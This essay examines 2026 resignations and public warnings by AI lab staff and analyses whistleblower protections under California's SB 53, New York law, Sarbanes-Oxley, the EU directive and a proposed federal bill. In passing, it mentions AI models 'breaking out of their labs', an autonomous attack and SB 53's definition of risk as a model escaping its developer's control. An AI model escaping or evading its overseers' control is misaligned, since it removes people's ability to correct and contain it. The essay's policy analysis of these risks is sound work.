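Respondents to the survey said what they thought they would do, and resigning wasn't one of the options. Kaptein suggested that later studies add it. That is a large gap for AI labs, since most public warnings from their staff have come with a resignation.

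### What a resignation takes away

A hypothetical example illustrates Hirschman's worry about an organisation losing its best critics. Suppose a safety team of 20 has five members who would each object to a rushed launch 60 per cent of the time, and 15 who would each object 10 per cent of the time. Managers can expect four or five objections. If the five most concerned people resign, that falls to one or two. Losing a quarter of the team has removed two-thirds of the expected objections, and managers may think that the team's worries have eased.

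OpenAI's safety staff shrank in a similar way in 2024. After Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned in May, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. The departures continued, and Gizmodo joked about how often the company's safety leaders left.

A resignation is a smaller loss for the industry than for the company. Leike went to Anthropic, and Schulman is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company. Both signed the July 2026 letter about slowing AI. Resignations can also make managers more attentive to the staff who remain, as Andrew Freedman argued about OpenAI's August pause, but only if managers expect more people to leave and would find them hard to replace.

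### Four resignations in 2026

Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in February over the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she did not think advertising was bad in itself, since models are expensive to run. She worried about what people had confided to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* mentions medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, which advertising could exploit to manipulate users.

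OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig expected the company to break these promises because it was building what she called an "economic engine" that gave it an incentive to break them. Advertisers are customers, so this comes close to an objection to outside commercial pressure. But Hitzig was predicting that pressure, and nothing public suggests that an advertiser had asked OpenAI to break a promise.

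Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned the same week and warned that the "world is in peril". He wrote that the team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. Outsiders can't tell whether he meant pressure from a customer, Anthropic's leaders or the general rush to compete, and a manager who wanted to fix the problem would not have known which to address.

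Jacob Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and was not on the safety staff. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that he was at OpenAI until July 2026. He then joined Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. Hirschman would expect a dissatisfied customer to move to a more careful competitor in this way. About two months later, on 8 September, Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry altogether.

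Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful. His complaint is about competition, which is a commercial pressure in a broad sense, but a lab cannot refuse it the way it can refuse a partner's request.

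David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. After resigning, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

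Robinson blamed the problem on temperament more than greed. Mint quotes him writing of "unimpeded optimism" and of people who had "succeeded through their extreme confidence". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, as it had just done with GPT-6.1 Astra. Both could be right, since a company can cancel one launch and still leave too little time before the others.

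A fifth resignation that year did concern a named customer. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, left in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She said she objected mainly to the process and respected Sam Altman and the team. OpenAI pointed to the limits in the agreement.

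| Who resigned | Safety staff? | Objection | Source of the pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitzig, OpenAI | Partly; she also worked on pricing | Advertising built on users' confidences | OpenAI's own business plan; advertisers as a future risk |
| Sharma, Anthropic | Yes | Values giving way under pressure | Cannot be traced |
| Coxon, Anthropic | No | A race to superintelligence | Competition between labs |
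| Robinson, OpenAI | Yes | Too little care between launches | The lab's own culture |
| Kalinowski, OpenAI | No | Too little deliberation over military use | A named customer, the Pentagon |

None of these people blamed a cloud provider or an investor. Perhaps cloud providers and investors rarely push for anything that staff consider unsafe. Staff also might not mention such pressure when it exists, because a researcher who sees only a launch date would blame the lab culture that seems to produce such dates, and one who has read the contract behind it probably has a duty to keep it confidential.

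### Two people who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post that Coxon was "correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, though current models posed relatively little risk.

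Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan notes that Coxon's resignation, unlike earlier ones, drew public support from current staff. That support made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee, and Hubinger and Marks knew far more about alignment than he did.

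Their posts are reasonable evidence that senior researchers at Anthropic feel able to speak bluntly about the dangers of AI, but weaker evidence that staff feel backed in general. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, in The Business Times, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei had himself put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, so Hubinger's figure was hardly a challenge to him. Saying that the company had no plan was bolder. But Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing, and punishing two well-known safety researchers that week would have badly damaged its reputation.

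A better test would be for a junior tester to publicly criticise a particular launch, or a deal with Amazon or Google, but nobody at Anthropic is known to have done so.

Marks also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, which seems to contradict Kennedy and Anderson's finding that higher-ranking people object less. The two are compatible if senior people worry more about the technology but think better of their own company's conduct. A research leader could believe that AI might kill everyone and that the lab should therefore stay ahead of less careful rivals. Coxon attributed this reasoning to Anthropic.

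### Open letters

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was supplying AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Several thousand signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

This is the clearest case of an AI company turning away a named customer because its staff objected. Most of the signatories were ordinary engineers, though, and the contract was small compared with Google's advertising business. A lab would find it much harder to refuse the company that supplied its servers. The victory was also limited, because the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

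In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous route to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to protect people who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they did not feel safe signing openly. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy later that year, but a US senator had also been pressing the company on the subject, so the letter may be only part of the reason.

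*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had far more signatories. They warned of "a real risk" that AI which automates AI research would advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

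The website for the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 1,171 signatories in late July, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and research chief Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

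### Can a chief executive dissent?

Amodei has more power over Anthropic's practices than anyone, so his signature on a public letter is better described as lobbying for a rule that would also bind his competitors than as principled dissent from those practices. Signing carried little risk for an Anthropic researcher, since the chief executive had signed too. The number of signatories is therefore very weak evidence of how many would oppose their own managers over a launch.

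The letter was closer to dissent for signatories at companies whose leaders were less supportive of it. Google responded with a general statement that it was committed to developing AI safely. But even there, employees signed alongside vice-presidents, and the signatories did not accuse any company of wrongdoing or ask any to stop what it was doing. By contrast, the staff who wrote to their own leaders about the Pentagon that year asked for a specific refusal that could cost their employers money.

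A letter that is safe to sign can still be useful. Schulman wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Worried reviewers may each stay silent because they expect someone else to speak, or because they think they are alone. A public list of names at least shows them that they are not alone, and a tester who finds a manager's name on it can more easily start an awkward conversation.

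The signatories wrote to a government because they believed no lab could slow down alone without falling behind. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented on the website that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Labs could try to agree among themselves, but antitrust authorities might object, and an agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

A government rule would also help labs deal with outside commercial parties. If a lab delays a launch by choice, its cloud provider can promote a rival's model instead, but the provider has no better alternative if the law delays every lab. The lab's negotiator can blame the law, and the safety team no longer has to defend every week of testing as a strain on the partnership.

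Sceptics can argue that appealing to Washington let the signatories sound worried without asking their own employers to give anything up. The statement did not commit them to slowing down if the government did nothing. Schulman seems to have seen this weakness, because he also wrote that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

### What the warnings changed

Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that the political reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from lab staff and included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. Their attention had several causes. Representative Lori Trahan complained in a single sentence about resigning safety researchers and models "breaking out of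 their labs". Coxon might have had a much smaller audience without the attack on Hugging Face that July.

On 10 September, sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the senators hoped to introduce it within about a week. But as Thune told Reuters in July, he was already working on the bill well before Coxon resigned, so the resignation may have made the bill more urgent but can't have prompted it.

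One resignation had helped get senators' attention, but it did not produce agreement on what the bill should contain. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not reached agreement.

Company policy changed faster. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Altman quickly promised similar access at OpenAI, but the agreements OpenAI announced in November disappointed the researchers it had fired.

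Amodei gave AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face attack, not Coxon's resignation, as the two main reasons for his new caution. He may have preferred not to credit a critic, but Anthropic had already called in June for the option of slowing down, and the three-part plan probably took more than four days to prepare. The resignation could still have affected when he published and how firmly he committed the company. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes him as warning that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks more acute, which is close to what Marks had written that week. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them.

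### Staying or leaving

The best argument for staying is that employees have access to unreleased models. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because people inside the company had tested it and reported what they found, which nobody who had resigned over the summer could have done. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left OpenAI the day it released GPT-6 Astra would have been two versions behind within eleven weeks.

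Staying has practical benefits, but it also has a moral drawback, because a respected safety researcher makes a lab look more careful to customers, investors and regulators even if managers ignore everything the researcher recommends. Staff can also easily keep postponing a resignation, because there will always be another launch at which one more careful person might make a difference.

People who leave can speak more freely, and the public has more reason to believe them because they have given up a salary to do it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but thought OpenAI's pace made that nearly impossible. His essay was persuasive partly because he had stayed for three and a half years and could describe 12 launches firsthand.

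How much a resignation achieves also depends on how specific the warning is. Hitzig named a product and the promises she expected OpenAI to break, so a journalist or regulator can check in a year or two whether she was right. Sharma's warning gave them much less to check. Departing staff who cannot reveal the details might still be able to say whether the pressure came from the lab's leaders or from another company, which would be more than most have told the public.

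The argument for staying is weaker when a partner controls the release, because even a manager who agrees with the researcher may be unable to stop it. A public warning can reach the partner's customers and shareholders, whom the safety team could not reach through a manager. But a researcher can resign only once, so it makes sense to tell managers exactly which decision would make the researcher leave, while there is still time to change it.

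## Does the law protect a warning about a partner or investor?

Researchers who stay at a lab and report a danger need to know whether the lab can legally punish them for it. Suppose a cloud provider releases a lab's new model to users abroad without the safety review the two companies had agreed on, much as Microsoft did in India. The lab is American and privately owned, and the provider is publicly traded. A safety researcher at the lab reports the release. The provider complains, and the lab takes the researcher off the project.

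Legislators wrote most American whistleblower laws with only the whistleblower's employer in mind, but here a different company skipped the review. The researcher would have an easier case if an investor had persuaded the lab to skip it, because the researcher's own employer would then have done something dangerous.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, fits the case most closely because it specifically covers companies that train the largest AI models. Three months before it became law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics advising the governor, named whistleblower protection as a key way to make the industry more transparent.

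SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which fits a safety researcher well. It probably doesn't cover a salesperson who hears about the release from the provider. That person would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older law that protects any employee who reports a legal violation. SB 53 does not mention contractors or former employees.

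The researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

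SB 53 separately protects an employee who reports that the lab has broken the act's transparency rules, even if nobody is in danger. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they write that the act protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. This protection may be the more useful one for the researcher in the example.

In both cases the report has to concern the lab's conduct, so a complaint about the provider alone would fail, but the researcher can report the lab's decision to supply the model. California's transparency rules define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under that definition, the lab deployed the model when it gave the provider the model for release. The whistleblower chapter also refers to a developer's "deployment", but it adopts several of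 the transparency chapter's definitions without including this one, so a court would have to decide whether the word means the same thing there.

SB 53's transparency rules require a lab with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework promises a joint review before any release, a release without one may put the lab in breach. The lab may also break the rules if it tells the public that every model passes the review without good reason to believe it. If the promise appears only in a confidential contract, skipping the review breaches the contract but not SB 53. A lab can therefore give its staff more protection by including partner reviews in its published framework, but it has a reason to leave them out because skipping one could then put it in breach of SB 53.

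The researcher can report to a manager, a colleague in a similar role with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. The list does not include journalists, the provider's own safety staff or outside evaluators such as METR. Contact with outside evaluators figured in OpenAI's October dismissals. The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although members of the public can report AI incidents there. A researcher who reported to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5, and would therefore need a violation of law to report.

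Large labs must also offer an anonymous internal channel, which employees can use if they have a good-faith belief. The lab has to update the person who reported the concern every month and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Both deadlines are too slow for a launch in two weeks, but directors would eventually hear of the concern without an employee having to take one of them aside, as one did with the India test.

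In court, the researcher would have to show that the report probably contributed to the reassignment. The lab would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons". This makes a motive easier to prove. It is also risky for a lab to remove someone at a partner's request, as Andersen removed Carl Bass, because a partner's complaint about the report is hardly an independent reason. A judge can order the lab to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider how the punishment might frighten colleagues.

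The maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules is $1 million per violation, which is small relative to a large lab's revenue. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

SB 53 protects staff much less when the outside party is the federal government. Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A researcher who objected to the Pentagon's lawful use of a model would have to rely on another law for protection.

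### New York

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law applies to every industry and covers employees, former employees and many individual contractors. It protects them when they report an employer's practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York because most states protect only reports of illegal conduct.

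Section 740 also protects employees who object to such a practice or refuse to take part in it, which could cover a tester who declines to sign a release form. But the practice must again be the employer's, so the researcher would have to complain about the lab supplying the model. An employee in a New York office could use the law, but a colleague who works in San Francisco normally could not.

The word "specific" causes difficulty in both states. A researcher who knows only that nobody reviewed the model has a complaint about procedure and may be unable to name a danger. Rosie Campbell did not think the model in India had posed a huge risk, so she would have struggled to meet this test, however strongly she felt about the precedent. A researcher whose tests show the model giving usable instructions for a weapon would have a much better case. A lab that cuts testing short may therefore leave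 its staff without the evidence they need for legal protection.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and *Lawson v. FMR*

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of securities rules. The ban also applies to a listed company's contractors, but for years it was unclear whether the law protected the contractors' own employees.

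In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's private contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for private companies that managed and advised Fidelity's mutual funds, which were subject to the act but had no employees of their own. Both said they had suffered retaliation for raising concerns about the funds. Writing for the majority, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed to Enron, whose outside accountants and lawyers had been well placed to see the fraud and had feared retaliation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling could cover even a babysitter employed by someone who works at a public company.

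A private lab that supplies a model to a listed cloud provider could count as its contractor, although the court did not define the limits of that rule. Sarbanes-Oxley would then protect a report about the provider's conduct, which the two state laws do not clearly protect. The subject of the report is a problem, however, because releasing a model without a review isn't fraud. It could become a securities matter if the provider had told shareholders that every model passes the joint review, and the researcher reasonably believed that this was false and important to investors.

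An investor does not commit fraud by pressing a lab to launch early. But a lab that lists its own shares, as Anthropic did in November, comes directly under section 806, so its safety staff have some protection if they report that the company is misleading shareholders about its testing.

### The securities rule and the 2024 complaint

A researcher may hesitate to contact a regulator because of a confidentiality agreement. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce such an agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards.

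In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. They asked the commission to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. No resulting penalty is publicly known.

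The rule is useful but narrow for the researcher in the example. The lab could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop the researcher from telling the SEC that the provider had misled its shareholders. The rule would not cover a warning to a health agency about biological weapons. The SEC enforces the rule, so the researcher would not automatically receive compensation if the lab broke it.

### The European directive

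The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches in the organisation where they work or in any other organisation they have been in contact with through their work. This includes the cloud provider. The directive also covers contractors, former staff and shareholders. It requires only that they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it.

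From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The act requires companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Skipping a contractual review might break that rule if the review was how the lab met its legal duty and the release reached users in Europe, but skipping it does not in itself break the rule.

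EU member states apply the directive through their own employment laws, so a researcher in a lab's Dublin or Paris office has a far better claim than one in California.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a US Senate bill, would fill much of the gap at federal level. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI staff from going to the government. Grassley had written to Sam Altman about OpenAI's agreements in 2024.

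The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report either an AI-related violation of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI. That wording doesn't require the failure to be the employer's, so the researcher could report that the provider released a dangerous model, that the lab did nothing about it, or both.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal law has used this standard for decades to protect government employees, and courts have not required a catastrophe. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. A researcher who saw a partner storing a model carelessly could report that without predicting that anyone would die.

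An employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The US Senate text rules out contracts that waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The bill bars court claims brought more than six years after the retaliation, with some qualifications, but the Labor Department complaint follows the procedures of an aviation safety law that allows only 90 days. A researcher who waited a year could therefore be too late to file the initial complaint.

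| Law | Who may receive the report | Does the provider's own conduct count? | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Managers, certain colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Only through what the lab did | Court orders, legal fees, remedies under other state laws |
| New York, section 740 | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer | Only through what the lab did | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
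| Sarbanes-Oxley | Supervisors, colleagues who can investigate, federal agencies, Congress | Yes, if it is a listed fraud or securities breach | Reinstatement, back pay, costs |
| EU directive | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | Yes, if it breaches the AI Act | Vary by country |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Supervisors, colleagues who can investigate, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Probably, if it is a failure to respond to a danger | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

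### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them. A filed amendment doesn't get a vote unless someone calls it up, and the Congressional Record (2026) shows that senators submitted at least 90 other amendments to the same bill on 24 June alone.

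In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports the attempt and describes the bill as still pending in early November. Republican senators blocked fast-track attempts on two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

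Congress has little time left to pass S. 1792, because any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026) has to start again. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain, with the two parties divided over military spending and Iran. If S. 1792 fails this month, Coons, an original sponsor who will be in the Senate majority, could bring it back.

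The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress overrode California's SB 53 without adding equivalent protection, safety staff there could have less than they do now. But Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill in November to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

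### Would rewards help?

All these laws try to make speaking up less risky. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied what happens when it can also earn the whistleblower money. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of the cases to light, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

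Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care companies often bill the government, and the False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government keep a share of the money recovered. Dyck and his co-authors concluded that financial rewards help explain the difference, though health care may differ in other ways and the study could include only frauds that somebody exposed. A reward might be necessary because, in 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

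Legal 500 notes that S. 1792 includes no reward. Adding one would be hard because existing schemes pay a share of the money the government collects. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent when penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, matching the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked would require a penalty of about $7 million to $20 million. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, and a warning that prevents a dangerous release may lead to no penalty. Legislators could offer a fixed payment instead, but an official would then have to judge how much preventing a disaster was worth.

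### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

Labs can reasonably worry that a whistleblower will reveal the design of an unreleased model. California's SB 53 deals with this by limiting who may receive a report and by exempting reports from public records requests. Officials who pass a report on must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The federal bill, S. 1792, has no equivalent clause and would let a researcher take information to any member of Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley has allowed the same for fraud since 2002, but a model's design could be more dangerous if leaked than a set of accounts, so adding California's safeguards to the federal bill would be sensible.

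Researchers also risk legal liability for disclosing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to the government to report a suspected violation of law. This protection may not apply if a model is dangerous but breaks no law. S. 1792 would forbid the lab to retaliate against the researcher at work, but it does not clearly prevent a partner from suing the researcher for disclosing its secrets.

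The objection about false alarms is harder to dismiss, because safety researchers report forecasts and many forecasts are wrong. Suppose a new law raises reports to a regulator from 10 to 40 a year, and the real dangers among them from 5 to 10. The share of false alarms rises from half to three-quarters, but the regulator learns of five more dangers. If each investigation costs $200,000, the extra reports cost $6 million, or $1.2 million for each additional danger found. That would be cheap for warning of the kind of disaster SB 53 describes, though the figure excludes the lab's losses from delays caused by mistaken investigations. Dyck and his co-authors found no evidence that the stronger rewards in health care led to more frivolous suits.

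Some employees might also report a danger to protect themselves from a dismissal they already expect. Under SB 53, a court order against retaliation does not stop the lab from disciplining or dismissing someone for unrelated conduct. But the lab would need good records, because it must meet the higher standard of proof. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised report on the warnings employees send in, which should give the first official evidence of how many there are.
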